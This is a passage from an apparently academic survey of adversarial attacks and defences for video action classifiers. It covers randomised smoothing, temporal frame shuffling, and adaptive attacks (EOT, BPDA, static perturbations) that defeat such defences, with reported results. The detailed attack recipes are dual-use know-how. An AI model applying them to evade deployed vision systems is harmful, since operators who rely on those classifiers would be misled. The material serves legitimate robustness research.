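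Dense attacks change every frame, so there is no clean neighbouring frame to copy from. Against these attacks, Jia and colleagues used a spatial defence called ComDefend, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs each frame separately. The table gives their results on UCF-101 in per cent. They ran the sparse attack on a network that reads frames in sequence (CNN+LSTM) and the dense attack on C3D.

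| Classifier and input | No defence | Spatial defence | Temporal defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM, clean | 78 | 66 | 76 |
| CNN+LSTM, sparse attack | 31 | 55 | 64 |
| C3D, clean | 89 | 81 | 88 |
| C3D, dense attack | 59 | 73 | 59 |

The temporal defence lowered accuracy on clean videos by only one or two points, but it did not help against the dense attack. To choose between the two defences, Jia and colleagues classified each frame on its own and counted the frames whose label differed from both neighbours. They took a low count to mean a clean video, a medium count to mean a sparse attack and a high count to mean a dense attack. On a mixture of 500 clean and 1,000 attacked videos, the complete system raised accuracy from 26% to 48%. The classifier had been wrong on every attacked video before the defence, so the system probably corrected the labels of about a third of them.

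*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) objects that Jia and colleagues tested only against black-box attacks. Neither attack was designed to account for the defence.

*Defense for adversarial videos by self-adaptive JPEG compression and optical texture* (Cheng, Wei and colleagues, 2021) uses motion to set the strength of JPEG compression. The method estimates where the moving foreground object is and chooses a JPEG quality that should suppress the perturbation without losing too much of the video. It also computes optical flow, the apparent movement of each pixel between frames, and turns it into a fine texture for editing the frames' brightness. Cheng, Wei and colleagues report that this restores classification performance on attacked videos. Both steps rely on motion estimates from a video that the attacker may already have altered.

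### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the smoothed classifier g as

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ),

where f is the ordinary classifier and η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for each colour value. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against, and can be thought of as drowning them out. In practice, the operator estimates the probabilities by counting votes. Cohen and colleagues' procedure gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of unattacked images with 100 noisy copies of each.

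The method needs a classifier that can recognise noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Hwang and colleagues applied smoothing to video classifiers without retraining them. They tested five noise levels on their 1,900 Kinetics clips against an I-FGSM attack with a budget of 4/255, designed without knowledge of the defence. The results for I3D were as follows.

| σ, with pixels scaled 0 to 1 | σ on the 0–255 scale | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
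|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 2 | 99.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.016 | 4 | 98.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.03 | 8 | 92.9 | 15.0 |
| 0.06 | 15 | 77.9 | 44.4 |
| 0.12 | 31 | 43.1 | 36.9 |

Noise about as large as the adversarial perturbation had almost no effect, because random noise affects a classifier far less than a perturbation of the same size. The noise has to be several times larger to counteract the perturbation. At a noise level of 0.12, the attack made little further difference, but the noise alone had already cut I3D's accuracy by more than half. Hwang and colleagues chose 0.06 as the best compromise. When they raised the perturbation limit to 16/255, accuracy at that noise level fell to 12.1%.

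*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) avoids retraining the classifier by placing a denoising network in front of it. The system adds noise to each copy, removes the noise with the denoiser D, classifies the result and takes a vote, so f(D(x + η)) replaces f(x + η). The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, which is much easier than recognising adversarial perturbations, and its training data is unlimited.

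Researchers have trained denoisers either to reproduce the original image or to make the classifier give the cleaned image the same label as the original. The second kind can be trained with a substitute classifier if the real one is inaccessible, and the researchers used this approach to protect commercial image services run by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. More recent versions use a diffusion model as the denoiser, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes.

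Denoising also helped on video. With a denoiser trained on noise of 0.25, I3D scored 88.3% on clean clips and 60.1% on attacked ones, compared with 77.9% and 44.4% for plain noise. With a denoiser trained on noise of 0.12, it scored 98.5% on clean clips but only 3.0% on attacked ones. Hwang and colleagues chose the noise levels using the same attack they report results for, which probably inflates the results for both methods a little.

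### How much the guarantee covers

Smoothing differs from the other transformations in this section because it comes with a proof. Suppose f assigns noisy copies of x to one class with probability at least p_A, and to any other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a standard normal variable falls below 2.33 in 99% of draws. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes.

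For a video with σ = 0.06 and 99% agreement, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is at most 0.01. The radius is then 0.03 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.14. A 32-frame clip has 4,816,896 colour values. If an attacker changes every one by 4/255, the length of the perturbation is

(4/255) × √4,816,896 ≈ 34,

which is nearly 250 times the radius. A perturbation of length 0.14 could change only about 1,270 of the 4.8 million values, each by a single step on the 0–255 scale.

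Within that radius, the guarantee holds against any attacker, including one who knows the whole defence. It ensures only that the model's answer will not change, so if the answer on the clean video is wrong, it stays wrong under attack.

An attack may or may not succeed beyond the radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same p_A and p_B would change its prediction, but a particular video network may not be that classifier. I3D still classified 44.4% of clips correctly under perturbations that could be as long as 34, but this was measured against one attack, and the proof gives no reason to expect the same result against another.

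Part of the problem is that Gaussian smoothing certifies a round region around the input, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains, while a limit on how much each colour value can change defines a box. The corners of the box get farther from its centre as the number of values grows.

The operator also has to establish the 99% agreement by sampling. To be 99.9% confident of it, they would need about 690 noisy copies of the clip, all with the same answer. Hwang and colleagues used ten copies in their comparison of defences. At 99.9% confidence, ten unanimous votes would certify a radius of only about 0.0002.

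More noise would enlarge the radius, but covering a perturbation of length 34 at 99% agreement would require a σ of about 15, or fifteen times the full brightness range. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, and a video classifier trained on noisy clips might do better than I3D. Their noisiest ImageNet classifier, trained with σ = 1, classified 44% of unattacked images correctly. On a clip, 99% agreement at that noise level would certify a radius of 2.3, about a fifteenth of what is needed.

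## Reordering frames

Temporal shuffling, the best-known input-augmentation defence made for video, changes which frames the classifier receives and their order, but not the pixel values within each frame. Hwang and colleagues posted it as a preprint in 2021 and published it in *Neural Networks* in 2024. It relies on the observations that video classifiers still recognise most actions when the frames are out of order, but most adversarial perturbations stop working when their frames are reordered.

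### Recognising actions without motion

To find out how much classifiers depend on motion, Hwang and colleagues replaced all the frames of a clip with copies of a single frame, trying each frame in turn. They used 1,900 Kinetics clips that the four classifiers had all recognised in their original form. Accuracy on the motionless versions was 62–69%, compared with 0.25% for guessing among 400 classes.

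They then kept all the frames, but divided each clip into chunks and shuffled the frames within each chunk. Longer chunks lowered accuracy, but even when one chunk covered the whole clip, all four classifiers did better than on a single repeated frame. Shuffling rows of pixels in the same way lowered accuracy much more.

Scenery and objects often reveal the action. The classifiers always recognised a clip of a rider on a horse at a breeding farm, whatever the order of the frames. They did moderately well on a clip of someone getting a tattoo, where the tattoo machine is a clue but the background is not, and badly on a clip of someone eating chips, which shows little more than a hand in front of a wooden wall.

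### Perturbations that work in one position

Hwang and colleagues repeated the single-frame test on clips they had attacked with I-FGSM at a budget of 4/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Input | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean clip, one frame repeated | 69.1 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 67.4 |
| Attacked clip, unchanged | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Attacked clip, one frame repeated | 61.1 | 60.4 | 52.9 | 45.9 |

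Replacing every frame of an attacked clip with copies of a single frame from it raised I3D's accuracy from 0.3% to 61.1%. The copied frame kept its perturbation, which still matched the image underneath, but the attacker had designed that perturbation for only one of the clip's 32 positions, and it now filled them all. I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN recovered 85–88% of the accuracy they had on clean motionless clips, while X3D recovered only 68%.

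Shuffling probably doesn't work mainly by breaking a pattern that the perturbations form over time, because an attack can do well without much coordination between frames. Hwang and colleagues tested this by computing a perturbation for each frame separately, as if the others were unattacked, and then putting the perturbed frames together. This attack cut accuracy to between 1.0% and 11.8%, almost as low as the ordinary attack did.

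The position of each perturbation seems to matter more. When Hwang and colleagues used I-FGSM to attack a clip made of identical frames, the perturbations clearly differed from one frame position to another.

The networks' design explains some of this. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, attacked one frame at a time and found that some positions were far more vulnerable than others. I3D's early layers reduce 32 frames to eight sets of features. Each first-layer filter covers five frames but gives most weight to the last, with an average weight of 0.10 compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the others, so I3D relies mainly on frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. SlowFast has a similar four-frame pattern because its slow pathway uses only every fourth frame, starting with the first. Its fast pathway uses every frame, so frames 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29 enter both pathways.

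With a budget of 8/255, perturbing only frame 31 fooled I3D on 99% of clips, and perturbing only frame 29 fooled SlowFast on 96%. The ir-CSN network treats its input frames evenly, but perturbing its first frame fooled it 91% of the time. A viewer sees the altered frame for 33 or 40 milliseconds, and hardly anyone noticed it in a test with 15 people.

### The shuffling algorithm

The defence has two parameters. h₁ is the farthest that a run of frames may move, and h₂ is the number of frames in the run. The algorithm fills a new clip of T frames from left to right. At position t, it does the following:

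1. Draw a random starting frame t′ between max(t − h₁, 1) and min(t + h₁, T − h₂ + 1), and draw again if t′ = t.
2. Copy frames t′ to t′ + h₂ − 1 of the incoming clip into positions t to t + h₂ − 1 of the new clip.
3. Move on to position t + h₂.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 2. On a ten-frame clip, the draws might go as follows.

| Positions to fill | Allowed starting frames | Draw | Frames copied |
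|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2–5 | 4 | 4, 5 |
| 3–4 | 1, 2, 4–7 | 2 | 2, 3 |
| 5–6 | 1–4, 6–9 | 8 | 8, 9 |
| 7–8 | 3–6, 8, 9 | 4 | 4, 5 |
| 9–10 | 5–8 | 7 | 7, 8 |

The classifier receives frames 4, 5, 2, 3, 8, 9, 4, 5, 7, 8. Frames 4, 5 and 8 appear twice, while frames 1, 6 and 10 are missing. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so frames can repeat or be left out, unlike cards in a shuffled deck. The rule against t′ = t ensures that no frame stays in its original position.

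Longer runs preserve more of the real motion, which helps on clean videos, but they also preserve more of the perturbation's pattern over time. Hwang and colleagues tried many combinations and chose different settings for each classifier:

- I3D: h₁ = 3, h₂ = 4
- SlowFast: h₁ = 2, h₂ = 2
- ir-CSN: h₁ = 16, h₂ = 2
- X3D: h₁ = 16, h₂ = 1

The small values of h₁ suit networks that rely on every fourth frame. In SlowFast, a perturbation made for one vulnerable position also works in the others, which are four, eight or more places away. Hwang and colleagues therefore kept h₁ below 4, so that a frame can't move from one vulnerable position to another. Every run moves by one, two or three places, so the positions I3D relies on most also always receive frames from positions it relies on little.

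An operator therefore has to fit the settings to the classifier. Hwang and colleagues could do this because they had adversarial videos to test with. As with smoothing, they chose the settings using the same I-FGSM attack as in their main results, which probably inflates those results a little.

Because a single random shuffle may happen to give a poor result, the system shuffles each clip ten times, classifies all ten versions and combines the results. This takes ten passes through the classifier instead of one. With I3D, using ten shuffles instead of one raised clean accuracy from 96.5% to 97.7% and accuracy under I-FGSM from 92.2% to 94.1%. Going from ten shuffles to 100 added at most 1.5 percentage points on any of the four classifiers.

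### Results against an attacker who does not expect shuffling

Hwang and colleagues tested the defence against I-FGSM and two attacks designed for video. The flickering attack, from *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020), changes the overall colour of each frame. The one-frame attack concentrates on a single frame, and they ran it with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy with shuffling, in per cent.

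| Classifier | Clean | I-FGSM, 4/255 | I-FGSM, 8/255 | I-FGSM, 16/255 | Flickering | One frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7 | 94.1 | 92.0 | 89.0 | 82.8 | 97.7 |
| SlowFast | 95.9 | 89.1 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 95.4 |
| ir-CSN | 88.1 | 70.3 | 62.2 | 49.6 | 71.2 | 86.5 |
| X3D | 90.8 | 37.6 | 21.1 | 10.3 | 73.3 | 48.3 |

Without the defence, the classifiers scored below 10% against I-FGSM and the one-frame attack, and 29–37% against flickering. Shuffling therefore undid most of the damage for I3D and SlowFast. Jiang and colleagues found a similar result under PGD with a different network and dataset, which suggests that the benefit is not limited to Hwang and colleagues' setup. But none of these attacks accounted for the defence. A version of I-FGSM that accounts for shuffling cuts accuracy to 6.2% or less on all four classifiers, as the next section explains. Plinskiy and colleagues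 also account for the defence in their attacks where they can, which may be why they found almost no benefit against I-FGSM. Robust accuracy in their tests was 5.3% with shuffling and 5.2% without.

The one-frame attack had no measurable effect on I3D with shuffling because of how the algorithm reorders frames. If the attacker perturbs frame 31, the last run in the new clip always has frame 28, 29 or 30 in position 31. The algorithm either drops the perturbed frame or moves it to position 28 or 32, and I3D doesn't rely much on either position.

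I3D lost only about five points when the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. The same increase weakened randomised smoothing far more, because the perturbation grew while the noise stayed the same. A perturbation in the wrong position apparently stays fairly harmless even when four times as large. Larger budgets did much more damage on ir-CSN and X3D, which suggests that some of the perturbation remained effective after the shuffle.

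Flickering was the most effective of the three attacks against shuffled I3D and SlowFast clips. One likely reason is that it changes the colour of the whole frame, so it does not need to line up with anything in the picture. A universal version also works on many different videos without being synchronised with them, so an attacker can project it into a real scene. A pattern made to work from any starting point probably depends less on the exact position of each frame.

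Hwang and colleagues also combined shuffling with noise, since shuffling disrupts a perturbation over time and noise disrupts it within each frame. Against I-FGSM with a budget of 4/255, a denoiser trained on noise of 0.12 raised ir-CSN's accuracy only from 8.3% to 10.7% on its own. Adding it to shuffling raised accuracy from 70.3% to 78.8%, but lowered accuracy on clean clips by one point. I3D already reached 94.1% with shuffling alone, and adding the denoiser raised this to 96.2%.

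### Why X3D stays weak

Shuffling raised X3D's accuracy under I-FGSM from 1.8% to only 37.6%. Plain randomised smoothing raised it to 63.0% and denoised smoothing to 74.4%, so shuffling was the worst of the three defences for this network.

To find the cause, Hwang and colleagues generated a perturbation for one frame of a clip, added it to a different frame and measured how often X3D still made a mistake. They found high transfer between frames. A perturbation made for frame 5 may also work at frame 9, so moving it there does not help the defender much. The ir-CSN network has the same weakness to a lesser degree, mainly between nearby frames, which is why both networks needed large values of h₁. With X3D, even letting each frame move anywhere in the 16-frame clip was not enough.

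Combining more shuffles did not help either. X3D scored 37.5% with one shuffle and 37.3% with 100. Extra shuffles correct mistakes that come from an unlucky order, but not mistakes that occur in nearly every order.

The one-frame attack also remained effective, holding X3D to 48.3%. With X3D's settings, each position draws from the 15 other frames, so the chance that a given frame is missing from a shuffled clip is (14/15)¹⁵, about 36%. Some of the 48.3% is therefore probably due to shuffles that dropped the perturbed frame rather than moving it somewhere harmless.

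Attackers can also produce this kind of transfer deliberately. *FeatureFool* (2025) puts the same pattern in every frame, and more than 60 of its 100 adversarial videos still fooled the classifier after a defence such as shuffling.

Combining shuffling with denoised smoothing brought X3D's accuracy under attack to 76.1%, only 1.7 points above denoised smoothing alone, and clean accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.3%. With gentler shuffling, in which runs of two frames moved at most two places, the combination scored 88.6% on clean clips and 79.6% on attacked ones. The original combination's advantage over denoised smoothing alone grew with the attacker's budget. At 16/255, the combination scored 68.4% and denoised smoothing 54.1%.

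### When the order of frames is the action

Putting a bottle into a bag and taking it out can involve the same frames in opposite orders, so an operator who needs to tell such actions apart can't treat frame order as expendable.

Hwang and colleagues examined this with artificial eight-frame videos of a simple shape moving across a background. The videos used eight shapes, eight backgrounds and eight directions of motion. Shape, background and direction all indicated the class in one dataset, shape and direction in a second, and only direction in a third. They trained a small three-dimensional network on each dataset and then randomised the frame order in the test videos. The network still classified the videos well when all three clues were available. When direction was the only clue, accuracy fell to 28.7% with all eight frames in random order, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

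They suggest that the remaining accuracy comes from short stretches that stay in sequence. For example, if the order is 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, a three-frame filter processes the groups 2–3, 2–3–4, 3–4–1, 4–1–5 and 1–5, with only two frames in the first and last groups. Three of these five groups run in one direction, so the movement within them still looks natural, though its speed may be wrong. Accuracy on the Kinetics clips was higher when more groups ran in one direction.

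A fully random order is as likely to reverse a stretch of frames as to preserve it. These stretches can reveal that a shape moved horizontally, but not whether it went left or right, unless its position in the frame indicates the direction. A network that always identified the axis and guessed the direction would score 50%, so a score of 28.7% does not mean that the tested network could still tell opposite movements apart.

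The settings for I3D are gentler than this, since runs of four frames keep their order and move at most three places. They lowered clean accuracy on Kinetics by only 2.3 points. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points for X3D and 11.9 for ir-CSN, which both needed frames to move much farther. Networks that treat all positions evenly therefore seem to need the shuffling that most disrupts motion.

Kinetics is also a favourable test for reordering, because frame order matters less there than on Something-Something, a collection of clips of people handling objects. The classes in Something-Something include pushing something from left to right and from right to left. *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (2017) tested ordered and shuffled frames on UCF-101 and Something-Something, and found that order was critical on the latter. In *VidConv* (2022), random order lowered the accuracy of five classifiers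 by between almost nothing and about 3% on Kinetics, and had a more obvious effect on the second version of Something-Something.

Even on Something-Something, some classifiers rely heavily on appearance. *Time Is MattEr* (2022) reports that TimeSformer still classified 62.0% of shuffled clips from this dataset correctly, a reduction of only 6.9%. Shuffling reduces such a model's accuracy only slightly because the model has learned little about frame order.

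Reordering frames can reduce accuracy more in models that make better use of frame order. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent video models on Something-Something, including two from the V-JEPA family, which learn by predicting abstract representations of missing parts of a video. The models kept moderate accuracy when whole segments changed places, but interleaving the frames destroyed it. On clips played backwards, the V-JEPA models were the most likely to change their answer to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. These reversed answers look plausible, which makes them worse for an operator than obviously absurd ones.

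*ORDO* (2026) measured how reordering frames affects video language models before and after training them to use frame order. Shuffling or reversing the frames lowered ordinary models' scores by about 9 points on TOMATO, a test of motion understanding. After the training, scores fell by 24 to 30 points, which removed nearly all of the improvement. Keeping pairs of neighbouring frames together recovered only about 1.5 points, so short runs like those used for SlowFast and ir-CSN may not preserve much of the motion that the trained models have learned to use.

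## How an attacker adapts to a transformation

The attackers in the main shuffling tests built their perturbations as if the classifier would receive the frames in order. An attacker who expects a transformation can include it in the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe the two standard methods in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*: expectation over transformation (EOT) for random transformations, and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for those without a usable gradient.

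### When the gradient misleads

A gradient-based attack may fail because no harmful perturbation fits within the budget, or because the gradient does not lead to the ones that do. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. A defence that relies on it looks robust until someone finds a better way to compute an attack direction. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

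Input transformations mask gradients in two ways. Rounding, as in JPEG compression, makes the output change in jumps, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. A random transformation may have a gradient, but it is correct only for one random draw, and the system will make a new draw when it processes the finished video.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is failing for this reason:

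- One large step works better than many small ones.
- An attacker without the model's gradient does better than one who has it.
- Random search finds adversarial inputs where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited budget leaves some inputs correctly classified.

Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. A model that combined it with adversarial training was 80% accurate against the designers' own attack, which had full access to the model. An attack that built its perturbations on a different model used less information but reduced accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30% with BPDA.

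### Averaging over random draws

EOT looks for a perturbation that raises the average loss over the defence's random draws:

max over δ of E[ J( f(T(x + δ)), y ) ].

This is the formula that transfer attackers use to avoid overfitting, except that T is now the defence itself. At each step, the attacker draws m versions of the transformation, T₁ to Tₘ, and averages their gradients:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇J( f(Tⱼ(xₙ)), y ) ) ).

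In a simple example, a video has two frames of one pixel each, and a defence swaps the frames half the time. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 1. Changes of δ₁ and δ₂ to the two pixels raise the loss by 3δ₁ − δ₂ in the original order and by 3δ₂ − δ₁ after a swap. The classifier makes a mistake once the loss rises by 1.5.

An attacker who ignores the defence uses the gradient (3, −1) and chooses the perturbation (+1, −1). This raises the loss by 4 in the original order but lowers it by 4 after a swap, so the attack works half the time. With EOT, the attacker averages (3, −1) and (−1, 3) to get (1, 1), and chooses (+1, +1). The loss then rises by 2 in either order, which is enough for the attack to work every time. Against a classifier with no defence, this perturbation is half as strong as the first one.

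An attacker doesn't need to approximate the gradient of temporal shuffling, because copying a frame to a new position has a simple gradient. The attacker computes the gradient for the shuffled clip, then adds the gradient at each position to the original frame that was copied there. In the earlier ten-frame example, the shuffled order was 4, 5, 2, 3, 8, 9, 4, 5, 7, 8. Frame 4 receives the sum of the gradients at positions 1 and 7. Frames 1, 6 and 10 receive no gradient from this draw, but they receive gradients from other draws that include them.

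The attacker may not need several draws per step, because successive steps use different draws and a long attack averages over them. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) repeated published attacks on five random defences with only one draw per step. The attacks used more steps or smaller ones where necessary, and still succeeded 96–100% of the time. Against Xie and colleagues' random resizing, 200 gradient computations were enough, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. Unlike the attacks in the main shuffling tests, these attacks passed every input through the defence.

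### Passing a gradient through rounding

With BPDA, the attacker runs the real transformation forwards but uses the gradient of a smooth stand-in on the way back. Most defences return something close to their input, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which changes nothing and has a derivative of 1. This gives

∇ₓ J( f(T(x)), y ) ≈ ∇_z J( f(z), y ) at z = T(x).

For JPEG, the attacker compresses the clip, computes the classifier's gradient on the compressed version, and uses that gradient to change the uncompressed one.

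Bit-depth reduction to eight levels shows why this works. It turns every value from 92 to 127 into 109, and every value from 128 to 163 into 146. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 124, and the attacker can change it by up to 8, in steps of 1. The true gradient is zero, because moving from 124 to 125 still gives 109, so an ordinary gradient attack leaves the value unchanged. An attacker using BPDA instead computes the classifier's gradient at 109 and, if it is positive, raises the original value. The first three steps, to 125, 126 and 127, don't change what the classifier receives, but the fourth reaches 128, which the transformation turns into 146.

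BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because the direction at each step is only approximate. Athalye and colleagues also found that the attack became much weaker or completely ineffective when the stand-in replaced the real transformation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass.

A poor approximation of a transformation can also make a defence look better than it is. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random selection of image transformations in random order, and its designers reported robust accuracy 24 times that of adversarial training. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, showed that the BPDA approximation used against BaRT was ineffective, and retested the defence with a stronger attack that uses the transformations' exact gradients.

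### The image defences under adaptive attack

Athalye and colleagues attacked all five of Guo and colleagues' transformations. They used EOT against cropping with rescaling, and BPDA with the identity function against JPEG and bit-depth reduction. They combined the two methods against total variation minimisation and image quilting, which are both random and non-differentiable. The attacks made an Inception-v3 classifier give the attacker's chosen wrong answer every time and reduced its accuracy to 0%, even with the strongest defence. The perturbations were no larger than the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered.

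Guo and colleagues had tried attacks with full access to the model and failed, which they attributed largely to the attacker not knowing the random draws. Athalye and colleagues succeeded knowing only the distribution of the draws.

Random resizing and padding failed in the same way. Xie and colleagues had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and accuracy fell to 32.8%. They considered an attack on a wider set computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new sizes and positions throughout the attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

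The same approach works when a network labels every pixel instead of the whole image. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested randomised JPEG compression and blurring against an attack that averaged over ten draws and used the identity function on the backward pass. The defended network did about as badly under this attack as an undefended one did under an ordinary attack.

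The result is the same for more recent classifiers. In *DRIFT* (unrelated to the work of the same name on robot-control models described earlier), Guesmi and Shafique (2025) compared attackers with and without knowledge of the defence. They used ImageNet photographs, a budget of 4/255 and four classifiers, including two vision transformers (DeiT-S and ViT-B/16). The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD. JPEG quality was 50, and BaRT applied five transformations to each image.

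| Classifier | JPEG, clean | JPEG, unaware attacker | JPEG, BPDA + EOT | BaRT, clean | BaRT, unaware attacker | BaRT, BPDA + EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 0 | 50.8 | 23.3 | 6.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 76.7 | 37.6 | 0 | 61.4 | 27.5 | 11.2 |
| DeiT-S | 81.0 | 19.1 | 0 | 74.1 | 28.6 | 5.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.1 | 35.5 | 0 | 68.8 | 31.2 | 7.3 |

BaRT kept a few per cent accuracy, but this may be due more to the attack's limits than to the defence's strength, since Sitawarin and colleagues had already found that BPDA works poorly against BaRT.

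### Guessing the defence without access to the target

The attackers above had the full target model. A transfer attacker has only a source model, but can put a guessed defence in front of it. If fₛ is the source model and G is the range of transformations the attacker expects, the attack maximises

E[ J( fₛ(T(x + δ)), y ) ], with T drawn from G.

The attacker follows the averaged gradient as before, using BPDA for steps such as JPEG compression, and then submits the finished video. The target computes fₜ(D(x + δ)), where fₜ is the target model and D is its real defence. The perturbation therefore has to transfer from fₛ to fₜ and from the guessed transformations to D. The attacker needs no access to the target for any of this.

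Many transfer attackers already do part of this work. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed Frequency Inputs* lists random resizing, padding, translation and scaling among the standard ways to improve transfer. For video, Wei and colleagues' temporal translation attack averages over shifts in time.

If the attacker's guess about the target's transformations is too narrow, the attack may fail on transformations outside it. An attack built on a fixed set of arrangements, for example, left Xie and colleagues' target with 32.8% accuracy. If the guess is too broad, the attack loses strength by guarding against transformations the target never uses. Wei and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of this loss, since attacks built with random frame positions fooled undefended targets much less often than those built with small time shifts.

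If the attacker guesses the wrong kind of transformation, preparing for it may not help. Averaging over crops, for example, gives no particular reason to expect a perturbation to survive a change in frame order. The attacker can include several kinds in G, but then has to find one perturbation that works for all of them. A transfer attacker also gets no feedback while building the video, so they cannot tell which mistake they are making.

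### Preparing video attacks for noise, rotation and colour changes

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Adversarial Example Attack Based on Video Augmentation*, tested how much this kind of preparation helps on video. Their attack, v3a, uses Gaussian noise, changes of shape (rotation, expansion and contraction) and changes of colour (brightness and saturation). It blends three altered versions of the video into one:

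T(x) = 0.5 T₁(x) + 0.25 T₂(x) + 0.25 T₃(x).

EOT would instead average the gradients of separately transformed videos. Transforming both the video and the perturbation at every step made the perturbation grow until it was clearly visible. Yin and colleagues therefore transform the original video once, before the attack starts, and then transform only the perturbation. The attack also perturbs only selected frames and penalises the perturbation's size.

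The attacked network extracts features from each frame and then processes them in sequence. The test used one UCF-101 video from each of the 101 classes, with 40 frames per video. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the attacker had full access to the network. The ordinary attack is an earlier sparse attack that v3a builds on.

| Transformation applied after the attack | Ordinary, untargeted | v3a, untargeted | Ordinary, targeted | v3a, targeted |
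|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 72.3 | 97.0 | 65.4 | 93.1 |
| Change of shape | 81.2 | 95.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 |
| Change of colour | 85.7 | 98.0 | 80.2 | 96.4 |
| All three | 57.1 | 89.1 | 49.5 | 84.2 |

Preparing for the transformations increased the average perturbation by only about 6%, and v3a still succeeded every time on untransformed videos. In a version that estimated gradients by querying the network, preparation raised the untargeted success rate against all three transformations from 80.2% to 93.1%.

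The attacker either had the target model or could query it, so these are not transfer results. The attacker also guessed the transformations correctly, since the tests used the same three kinds as the attack. Yin and colleagues argue that v3a should cope with unfamiliar transformations too, because any transformation raises or lowers pixel values. This argument is weak, because moving a frame also changes the values at each position, but averaging over noise and colour changes does not make a perturbation robust to movement.

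### Using the same pattern in every frame

For reordering, the attacker can do without averaging. Let π(t) be the frame that the defence puts in position t, and let the perturbation be the same pattern p in every frame. Then

(x + δ)(π(t)) = x(π(t)) + p for every t.

The right-hand side is the shuffled original plus the same perturbation, p. This holds for any frame order, even if the defence repeats some frames and drops others, because p is in every frame. The attacker therefore does not need to know the defence's settings.

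The equation does not guarantee that the attack will succeed, because the classifier may respond differently to the pattern when the video beneath it is reordered. But ordinary clips usually keep their labels after shuffling, so a strong static pattern has a good chance of still working, as FeatureFool's often did.

This makes the perturbation weaker. For a 32-frame clip, the attacker can choose only 150,528 values in a static pattern, compared with 4.8 million in an unrestricted one. Hwang and colleagues compared the two at the same budget of 4/255, on classifiers without a defence. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

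| Perturbation | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Same in every frame | 17.9 | 27.5 | 26.6 | 8.3 |

An attacker who prepares for shuffling by using a static perturbation loses about 18 percentage points of attack strength on I3D if the target does not shuffle. The loss is smallest on X3D. If the target does shuffle, the unrestricted perturbation does little damage to I3D, while the static one would probably leave accuracy far lower, though not necessarily at 17.9%.

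An attacker could settle for a compromise of four patterns, each lasting eight frames. With the settings for I3D, each run of four frames moves by at most three places, so on average about 81% of positions in the shuffled clip would still receive the pattern they had before. The attacker would have four times as many values to adjust as with a single pattern, but would have to guess that the frames do not move far.

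### Two versions of the shuffling results

Hwang and colleagues tested an EOT attack on temporal shuffling in both versions of their paper. For I3D with shuffling, the 2021 preprint reports 97.6% accuracy under this attack, while the revised version of December 2023 reports 0.6% when they combined EOT with I-FGSM.

The preprint suggests that shuffling allows too many frame orders for EOT to cover. But an attacker does not have to try every order, because the error in an average depends on the number of draws and how much they vary, not on how many draws are possible. The preprint's results also fit this explanation badly. The algorithm allows 419,904 sets of draws with the I3D settings and about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ with the X3D settings, yet EOT did much better against X3D.

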